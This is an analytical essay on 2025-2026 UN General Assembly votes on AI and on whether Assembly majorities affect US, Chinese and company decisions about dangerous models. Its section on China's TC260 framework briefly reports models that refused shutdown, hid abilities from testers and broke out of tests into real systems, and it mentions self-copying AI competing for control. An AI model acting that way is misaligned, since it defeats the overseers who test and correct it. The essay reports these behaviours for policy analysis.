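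The United States voted against all three Assembly texts on military AI in December 2025, but by Bessent's account it accepted a general principle of human involvement in talks with China alone. It therefore objects at least partly to the forum. In 2026 the two rivals preferred to look for a shared limit in private.

Washington and Beijing could use a channel between them to warn each other about a dangerous failure without telling a third country that uses the same model. The other 191 member states could not rely on the Global Dialogue for that information, because its agenda does not include sharing incident reports.

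### The Russian draft

In November, at Russia's request, the Second Committee approved a draft on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. A year earlier, only nine states had voted against the Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command, a much more sensitive subject.

Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors of the 13-paragraph draft. One paragraph calls for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life cycle, and the text excludes military uses. RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), based on the Russian delegation's account, also lists a central coordinating role for the UN, technology transfer, linguistic and cultural diversity, and digital sovereignty. Neither report describes a provision calling on developer states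 to test a model, disclose a failure or delay a release.

Another purpose of the draft helps to explain the opposition. Russia wanted governments to review the two bodies' first year, confirm their support, and set out conclusions in a negotiated text instead of leaving that to the Dialogue's co-chairs. The Group of 77 and China had sought something close to this in 2025 and failed to get it.

Reports differ on the date of the vote and the number of abstentions, but neither difference affects the outcome. The UN press release is dated 25 November. But Aleshin (2026), in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, reported the result at 6:31 that morning in Moscow, when it was still the evening of 24 November in New York, so the committee must have voted by the 24th. Russian reports give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes gives 47 and attributes that number to the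 UN. The UN's figure is probably right, although the committee's trade resolution also drew 47 abstentions and someone could have copied the wrong line.

### Why supporters of the Panel voted against it

Ireland, speaking for the European Union, argued that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was meant to influence a separate UN process on digital policy (presumably the review of the Global Digital Compact) before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay also voted against the draft.

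The United States objected that the draft favoured some technologies and approaches over others. It may have meant open-source AI, because RAPSI reports complaints that Russia had given open-source technology too much attention. Critics had also accused Russia of starting a parallel negotiation and of quoting selectively from the Geneva co-chairs' summary. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that his delegation had removed the most disputed provisions. Britain replied, correctly, that the vote itself showed a lack of consensus, though any government can prevent consensus by voting no.

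After the vote, Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said that his country had not wanted to split the consensus on AI. In Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), he accused Western countries of looking for pretexts to delay decisions, especially on technology sharing and development aid. The charge has some force against the United States, which opposed several of the 12 drafts covered in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026). It is weaker against the Europeans, who sponsored the American resolution of 2024, which called for much of the same help. In November 2025, only Argentina and the United States opposed a digital technology text in the same committee, according to United Nations voting records. The Europeans more likely objected to the procedure, and probably to the sponsor too.

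The supporters did not all want the same thing. Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI and setting its rules. Mexico voted yes but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue, a request similar to the European complaint. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. Without that money, a promise of technology transfer is of limited use to governments that cannot afford to send a specialist to the meeting where it is discussed.

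China voted in favour, along with Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял российский проект резолюции по искусственному интеллекту*, a report by the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva that cites the news agency TASS. The draft suited China because Russia had included the main requests that the Chinese ambassador made in Geneva. As far as the reports show, the text would require nothing new of Chinese AI companies. In September 2024 China had abstained rather than join Russia against the African Group, but this time it could support Russia and still side with many developing countries.

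### How the coalition changed after February

The table compares the November vote with the Assembly's appointment of the Panel's members in February. The November figures use the UN's count of abstentions.

| | February 2026, Panel members | November 2026, Russian draft |
|---|---|---|
| Where states voted | Full Assembly | Second Committee |
| For–against–abstaining | 117–2–2 | 79–57–47 |
| No recorded position | 72 | 10 |
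| Share of votes for or against | 98% | 58% |
| Share of all 193 members | 61% | 41% |
| Votes needed for two thirds | 80 | 91 |
| United States | Against | Against |
| European Union | For | Against |
| China | For | For |

The number of supporters fell by 38 between February and November, although 62 more states took a recorded position. At least 38 governments that had approved the Panel's members in February therefore did not support the Russian draft. AP (2026) reported that only two states voted no in February, so at least 55 of the 57 that voted no in November had not done so then.

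Some of the change was among developing countries. In February, Uruguay welcomed the list of experts on behalf of the whole Group, according to the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026). But at least 56 of the Group's 134 members did not vote for the draft, since one of the 79 votes in favour was Russia's. Not all of them opposed it, and many probably abstained, but the bloc that is supposed to provide the Assembly's majority on AI did not vote together.

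Some states voted against the developer state whose group they had joined. India and Qatar, which had joined Pax Silica early in 2026, voted for the draft that the United States opposed. Germany and the Netherlands sided with the United States in November, but in February, before they joined, they had backed the Panel against American objections. On the Chinese side, even if all 29 signatories of the World AI Cooperation Organization had voted yes, they would have supplied only 37% of the votes in favour. Membership is a poor guide to how a country will vote, though a single vote on a Russian text cannot settle how much influence either group has.

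Many of the states that voted no had supported the Panel from the start, and several objected because they thought Russia was interfering with the existing plan, so the split does not mean that governments have turned against the two bodies. It matters more for pressure on the developer states, because a strong resolution on testing would need votes from both camps. Norway helped to lead the September call for mandatory testing and then voted against the Russian draft, while much of the support for the draft came from governments that wanted technology and a larger role for the UN. No sponsor has yet written a text that offers each camp enough.

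The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December. Mills, writing on 2 December, described only the committee's vote. Committee results usually change little in the plenary, so the draft will probably pass. If opponents persuaded the Assembly to require a two-thirds majority, 79 votes would be 12 short. Russia could still reach two thirds without new supporters if 18 of the 57 opponents abstained, because 79 is just over two thirds of 118. Under the simple-majority rule, the committee vote would have been tied if 11 states had switched from yes to no.

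### The calendar for 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, after a new Secretary-General has succeeded António Guterres. The Panel is to publish its next annual report in time for the meeting. Before that, it plans thematic briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The brief on governance instruments could be the most useful to the majority, because the first report left open how effective they are.

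The Dialogue's co-chairs must also consult governments in New York on the "common understandings" that the 2025 resolution calls for, a task that looks harder after November. If the full Assembly adopts the Russian draft, its supporters can say that governments have already approved its wording, and its opponents can reply that 57 governments did not. Governments will agree most easily on general support for capacity-building, which nearly all of them already accept.

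The location also creates a practical difficulty. Almost every member state has diplomats in New York, which lowers the cost of attending, but few of these missions have an AI specialist. Anyone travelling from abroad needs permission to enter the United States. Xinhua reports that a US visa ban kept the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, away from the September debate for a second year. If the US government applied similar restrictions to foreign researchers or campaigners, it could affect who takes part in a meeting it didn't want.

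The co-chairs will send the result of their consultations to the review of the Global Digital Compact. The UN General Assembly resolution that created the two bodies schedules that review for the session that begins in September 2027, although Tanner and colleagues describe it as coinciding with the May meeting. Governments should therefore have at least four months between the meeting and the review to bargain over what happens next.

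The Panel's members serve until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Dialogue enters that review with a mandate for only one more meeting, as participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted, so it will end unless its supporters win a new decision. If it ends, the Panel's members will have about 21 months left in their terms after the last Dialogue, but no annual meeting of governments at which to present their findings.

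## Do the majorities change what developer states risk?

Political scientists disagreed about the value of UN approval long before the General Assembly voted on AI. Some think even strong governments want it, and others see it as an early step in a slow change of standards. Realists think great powers can disregard it. The decisions that the United States, China and one leading company made about dangerous models in 2025 and 2026 provide a rough test of these views.

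### Approval as something governments want

In *Collective Legitimization as a Political Function of the United Nations*, the political scientist Inis Claude (1966) described the UN as a "dispenser of politically significant approval and disapproval" of what states claim and do. He counted this role, which he called collective legitimization, among the organisation's major political functions. Newly independent countries were then using Assembly majorities to condemn colonial rule. The colonial powers could legally ignore the votes, but they kept having to defend themselves in public. The effort that American and Chinese diplomats put into the two 2024 resolutions on AI suggests that both governments wanted this kind of approval.

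A government that wants approval need not obey whoever gives it. Ian Hurd's 1999 article *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* distinguishes three reasons why a state might follow a rule: fear of punishment, its own interest, and a belief that the rule is legitimate and ought to be followed. The third requires the least effort from the rule's makers, because they don't have to enforce anything. The Assembly can hardly rely on it with the present American administration, which denies that the UN has a legitimate role in governing AI. China says that it wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, but the Assembly has not yet asked it to make a significant sacrifice on civilian AI.

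Hurd's 2007 book *After Anarchy* describes a case that is more encouraging for weaker states. In 1992 the Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya to make it hand over two suspects in the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya argued that the United States and Britain were refusing a fair trial in a neutral country, and many governments came to agree. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop applying the sanctions in September unless the two powers accepted such a trial. In August the United States and Britain agreed to a trial in the Netherlands under Scottish law.

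African governments had leverage because sanctions fail if enough countries stop applying them. Neither the United States nor China needs the Assembly's help to train a model. But both want foreign customers, and the United States also wants other governments to enforce its chip export controls. If a loss of legitimacy ever harms a developer state, it will probably be through lost foreign customers or weaker enforcement of those controls.

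### How a standard might spread

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, gives the standard account of slow influence. A norm, or shared standard of proper behaviour, begins when campaigners persuade a few governments. If enough governments accept it, others follow quickly, partly to protect their reputations. Finnemore and Sikkink call this a cascade. Eventually officials comply without thinking much about it.

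Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. It also matters which states adopt it, because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without certain critical states. In the campaign against land mines, France and Britain were critical because they made mines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not.

A third of the UN's membership is 65 states. Support for helping developing countries with AI passed that mark in March 2024, when 123 states sponsored the American resolution. Support for mandatory testing before release is far below it, since the September 2026 declaration reportedly had 22 supporters, with neither the United States nor China among them. If the theory is right, even 150 votes for mandatory testing would be unlikely to start a cascade while those two countries stayed out, because their companies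 would have to run the tests.

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal explain why governments might sensibly choose a weak agreement. They grade agreements by how binding they are, how precise they are, and how much authority they give to a third party. Soft law is weak in at least one of these respects. It is quicker to negotiate, leaves governments more control, and lets them learn about a problem before they settle the rules. The chance to learn first is useful with AI because the technology changes several times a year.

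Abbott and Snidal treat soft law as a step towards binding law in some cases and as the end point in others, so a soft text does not by itself mean that a harder one is coming. On AI, the Assembly has given a little authority to a third party, the Scientific Panel, but its requests on testing, at least, have become no more precise.

### Why a great power might not care

Raymond Aron (1954), in *Limits to the Powers of the United Nations*, thought that the veto was a symptom of the UN's weakness, not its cause, and that legal texts could not change "those strange monsters, the national states". John Mearsheimer argued more generally, in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little effect of their own. A realist would add that the Scientific Panel exists on terms that the United States and China could both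 tolerate.

A government gives up nothing by voting for safer AI, whether or not it would do anything if the United States ignored the result. Washington therefore learns very little from the vote about which supporters would restrict American products or hold up a trade agreement. James Fearon's work on signalling in the 1990s showed that a threat is more credible when a government loses something by making it or would lose something by backing down. A law that barred untested models from a country's market would be a much stronger signal than a vote, because the country would lose the product if the company refused to comply.

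The diplomatic effort of 2024 counts against the realist view but does not refute it. A few hundred hours of officials' time is worth little compared with the profits and military value of advanced AI. A developer state can value approval enough to spend that time seeking it and still value it far less than a release it wants to make.

### What recent writers expect from the UN

Most recent writers on AI at the UN take positions between these. Singh (2025), in a report from the Graduate Institute in Geneva, found that multilateral institutions, and the UN in particular, "play a convening and symbolic role" but lack the technical capacity or political coherence to govern AI. Chatham House called the 2025 architecture a "symbolic triumph" and thought it could still set important agendas.

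A later article, Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), is narrower and more practical. It accepts that the UN process cannot bind the United States or China, and argues that the process will be most useful for building shared baselines among other countries. Costa Rica suggested in Geneva that these countries aim for a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House would have this include common terms, comparable risk classes and compatible incident reports. Such standards could give importing countries some leverage. If 60 countries require the same test, a company cannot easily dismiss the requirement as peculiar to one regulator, and the company has only one test to pass.

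Three legal scholars are less hopeful about risk in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). They found very little in governments' Geneva statements about a forum that could keep AI from endangering peace or security. Access to the technology was the one recurring theme on which they thought the Dialogue could deliver commitments. Before the meeting, NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed that the Scientific Panel help develop a common framework for testing frontier models, which would be closer to a safeguard.

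Tanner and colleagues summarised a discussion whose participants doubted that the Assembly would achieve anything substantive unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem, such as responding to incidents with open-weight models. One speaker thought that the UN could at best coordinate existing institutions. Coordination suits a subject with dozens of overlapping initiatives, but it can do little about states that don't take part.

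### A simple model of a risky step

A small model helps to show where these writers disagree. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that a developer state is deciding whether to let a company take a risky step, such as releasing a powerful model early. It goes ahead if

B > pL + C

where B is its gain from the step, p is the chance of catastrophe that it believes in, L is its own loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of defying other states. Let B be 100, p be 1% and L be 2,000. The expected loss, pL, is then 20, so C must reach 80 to stop the step. The table shows how that requirement changes.

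| Situation | Gain given up by stopping (B) | Expected own loss (pL) | Cost of defiance needed (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Evidence raises p to 3% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| A rival also stops, and 60 of the gain came from beating it | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Both changes together | 40 | 60 | None |

Recorded votes and repeated resolutions affect C. In the starting case, they would have to impose a loss on the developer state equal to 80% of what it hopes to gain, and no vote on climate or tax has imposed a loss close to that share on the United States. Importing countries could raise C much further by restricting access to their markets, but they would do so through their own laws. C could be negative if a government's supporters at home enjoy watching it defy the UN.

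The Scientific Panel can raise p by persuading officials that a danger is larger than they thought, which doesn't require a majority to punish anyone. In the example, raising p by two percentage points halves the outside pressure required, though good evidence could also lower p. But the Panel has published no probability of catastrophe, and the White House official in charge of science policy had dismissed existential risk as an ideological fixation before the Panel had any members. The common testing framework that NYU CIC proposed would also affect p, probably more strongly, because it could produce results from particular models.

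A meeting that includes both rivals affects B. The Global Dialogue or private talks between the United States and China could serve as that meeting. Each rival must believe that the other will stop. If the developer state puts the chance of that at only 50%, it expects to give up 70 instead of 40, and C must reach 50 instead of 20. Reliable verification is therefore worth 30 in this example, more than the expected loss from a catastrophe in the starting case. The Assembly can call for verification, but it has no AI inspectors of its own.

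Suppose other countries would lose 20,000 in the same catastrophe. At a probability of 1%, their expected loss is 200, twice the developer state's gain, but the developer state doesn't count it. With C at zero, that state would stop only if it put p above 5%. If it counted everyone's losses, it would stop above about 0.45%. Between those two figures, it would take a step whose expected losses to the world exceed its own gain. Other countries might also gain from the new model, but in the starting case their gains would have to exceed 120 for the step to be worthwhile overall.

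A rule requiring compensation could add some of the foreign losses to L. If the developer state expected to pay for 40% of them, L would rise to 10,000 and pL to 100, which would cancel the gain. The Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice whether states owe such compensation for AI harm, as it did for climate duties. The Court's answer would not force any state to pay, and after a real catastrophe there might be little money left to pay with.

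Capacity-building, which governments had ranked first before Geneva, mostly leaves the developer state's calculation unchanged. Better hospitals and cyber defences would reduce losses abroad, which is a good reason to fund them, but the calculation never included those losses. Testing institutes are the exception, because they could produce evidence that changes p.

Real governments do not decide this way. The company and its investors receive much of B, while the public bears most of L, and an administration may care little about a loss that would fall after the next election. The model also assumes that stopping removes the whole danger. If a rival would take the same step anyway, stopping removes only part of it, and C must be higher than the table shows.

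### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It requires officials to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

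The stated reasons are cyber defence, national security and "global AI dominance". Neither the order nor the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cites a UN resolution, the Scientific Panel or a request from another country. The drafters named rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the places to protect. They mentioned foreigners only as adversaries who might attack American systems or steal American technology. In the model's terms, the order addresses p and L but leaves out other countries' losses.

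The order was more likely a response to what new models could do. A law firm's note on the legal site Mondaq says new frontier models prompted it, and the newsletter writer binarybreakaway (2026), in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, traces it to Anthropic's announcement in April that it would not release its Mythos model generally. The Panel's report cannot have prompted the order, because it came out a month later.

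Companies also appear to have weakened the order. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. He signed the scaled-back version 12 days later. Industry representatives had objected that a longer review would slow down releases (EDUCAUSE, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*). King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes a White House post denying that the government was overseeing models, on the grounds that this would chill free speech and innovation.

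The order probably has a modest effect on risk. It contains no specifics on safety testing, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The Commerce Department already had a voluntary programme for evaluating models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic joined it in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether the new arrangement will connect with that programme or run alongside it.

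The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, adds that the order will leave gaps if developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find a problem. It also describes how American policy has shifted from safety, such as making models follow human values, to security against outside attack. The Panel's concern about agents that ignore instructions is mostly a safety concern, and safety now gets less attention.

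Within weeks, the government took a much firmer measure, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, then letting it restore access at the end of June. This restriction was compulsory, although the June order had disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, wanted reassurance afterwards that they would keep their access to American models. A developer state had just been unusually cautious, and in the model, C was attached to stopping instead of going ahead. This case counts against the assumption that more foreign influence means less risk.

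Other American decisions of the period also show little sign of pressure from the Assembly. The White House describes a December 2025 order as protecting AI companies from the cost of complying with differing US state laws, a reason that belongs under B. On 5 June 2026, six months after 164 states voted to move towards an agreement on autonomous weapons, Trump signed a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. According to Tanner and colleagues, it ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as the Congressional Research Service notes, but the clause on contracts makes it harder for a supplier to refuse a use it considers unsafe.

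### China's rules on agents and loss of control

China requires some checks before launch, so its rules are formally stricter than the American order. Under measures it issued in April 2026, developers of highly autonomous decision systems, or of algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, must undergo an expert review organised by the authorities, according to CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026). They are exempt if a regulator has already approved the activity.

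China's reasons for the measures are mostly domestic. CSET, an American research centre, translated the draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. According to its summary, developers must set up or hire ethics committees to confirm that a technology does not endanger human lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* traces the measures to Chinese policies issued in 2022 and 2023, before the Assembly had adopted anything on AI.

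Separate rules cover companion chatbots. According to Conventus Law, providers must assess a service's security before launch and send the authorities the result if they have 100,000 or more people using it each month, or at least a million who have signed up. Supporters of mandatory testing want a similar duty for frontier models, but these rules deal with matters such as excessive use and the protection of minors.

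AI agents are closer to the Scientific Panel's main worry. In May 2026, Chinese regulators told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk and say that users should keep the final decision. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* describes the rapid spread of open-source agents in China and elsewhere since late 2025 as the background to the guidelines.

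The strongest language is in *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published on 14 September 2026. The committee warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development may outpace human foresight and control. It calls for research on common rules for catastrophic risk. It also describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test and into real computer systems. The Panel had raised some of the same concerns ten weeks earlier.

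The framework's preface and five governing principles, where the committee gives its reasons, cite no UN text. The principle on international cooperation names the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China created. The official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), presents the series of frameworks as carrying out President Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. The first version, from September 2024, already included a scenario in which AI copies itself and competes with humans for control, so the idea did not come from the Panel.

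The framework is also soft law. In a state television interview, reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng agreed that it was not compulsory but called it a yardstick that regulators could use to judge companies. Such a yardstick may have considerable force in China.

New capabilities abroad again seem to be part of the explanation. The day before the framework came out, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. The authorities had already begun work in July on a safety benchmark for large models to address concerns including data leaks and invented answers, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

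China does cite the Assembly when it addresses foreigners. Its July 2025 plan for international cooperation, published in English as the Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), refers to delivering on the commitments in the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact. One of the experts who explained Framework 3.0 to the public also praised its attention to multilateral coordination and to capacity-building in the global South, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Chinese safety policy thus now uses the Assembly's vocabulary, but on capacity-building, a subject that China itself brought to the Assembly in 2024.

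The formal rules leave outsiders with little information about how companies test their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, and for nine at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests without publishing the results. The count also includes models from before the Assembly's first resolution, so it cannot show whether disclosure has improved since China sponsored a text that encourages testing.

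### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos

A company can also decide how to handle a risk before its government does. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so they could fix their software.

Anthropic's reported reason has nothing to do with the UN. No Assembly resolution sets out when a developer should withhold a model, and the Scientific Panel had first met only the month before. Anthropic had strong reasons of its own to be cautious, including its legal exposure and its reputation for safety. A limited release to large organisations is also good publicity, so caution may have served the company's commercial interests too.

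The restraint was also brief. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so the company could sell most of the capability while limiting the part that worried it.

Yet this one decision seems to have affected officials in both Washington and Beijing within five months, and no Assembly text on AI seems to have done that. The decision worked mainly through p. Officials who might have dismissed a general warning now knew of a specific model that could break into computers, and they could imagine whose computers might be targeted. The Panel could offer such a demonstration only if a company or a government institute shared one.

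### Influence that is slow, or that nobody admits

These documents are a harsh test of influence. An administration that rejects global governance of AI would be unlikely to cite the UN in an executive order, even if someone who worked on the order had read the Panel's work. Norms can also take decades to spread, and the Assembly's first AI resolution is less than three years old. The missing citations alone are therefore weak evidence against influence. But unacknowledged influence should still leave traces, and some of them are fairly easy to look for.

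The most obvious sign of influence is borrowed wording. If a definition or category first appears in a UN text and later in a national rule, someone probably copied it, but both texts may draw on a third. The Congressional Research Service notes that parts of the June 2026 order resemble Biden's order of October 2023, which was also the model for the Assembly's first AI resolution. China's safety frameworks and the resolution it sponsored in July 2024 both go back to Xi's initiative. In both countries, then, the clearest influence is that of national policy on the Assembly.

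A better example of international influence comes from outside the Assembly. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised said that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law. The summary also lists the report among the sources for the incident-reporting rules in SB 53, a Californian law of September 2025. The speakers were anonymous, and both claims need checking against the legal texts. If they are correct, a scientific report has influenced law in both developer states, in California's case within about eight months of the report's first full edition.

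This supports those who believe in slow influence, and suggests that the influence need not be very slow. The Scientific Panel has a similar task, one of the same leaders and a wider membership, so its reports could have influence in the same way, though a report from July 2026 has had little time to do so. The Californian case also shows that such gains are vulnerable, since the federal government's order of December 2025 targeted differing state laws.

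Another sign that a government feels some obligation is an explanation of why its conduct is consistent with the rule or why its case is special. The United States gave one on nuclear weapons in 2025, when it voted against the Assembly's text but insisted that it already kept humans in control. It has offered other countries no comparable explanation about the testing of civilian models. The White House defended the voluntary design of the June order with an argument about free speech and innovation addressed to Americans.

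The most persuasive evidence of the majorities' influence would be restraint that put a developer state at a disadvantage. For example, the state might keep a testing rule that its companies wanted to drop and its rival lacked, with its officials on record citing the Panel or the views of other governments. In the June order, the government instead gave way when companies objected. Draft rules, committee testimony and memoirs could still reveal a concern about foreign opinion that officials left out of their published reasons, though some of that material will take years to appear.

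Before then, the countries that buy AI are worth watching. A ministry that uses the Panel's findings in its purchasing rules might get a company to run a test that neither the United States nor China requires. If the company then ran the same test for all its customers, the Panel would have changed a developer's conduct without any change in American or Chinese law. Such a change would first show up in company safety reports and government contracts.
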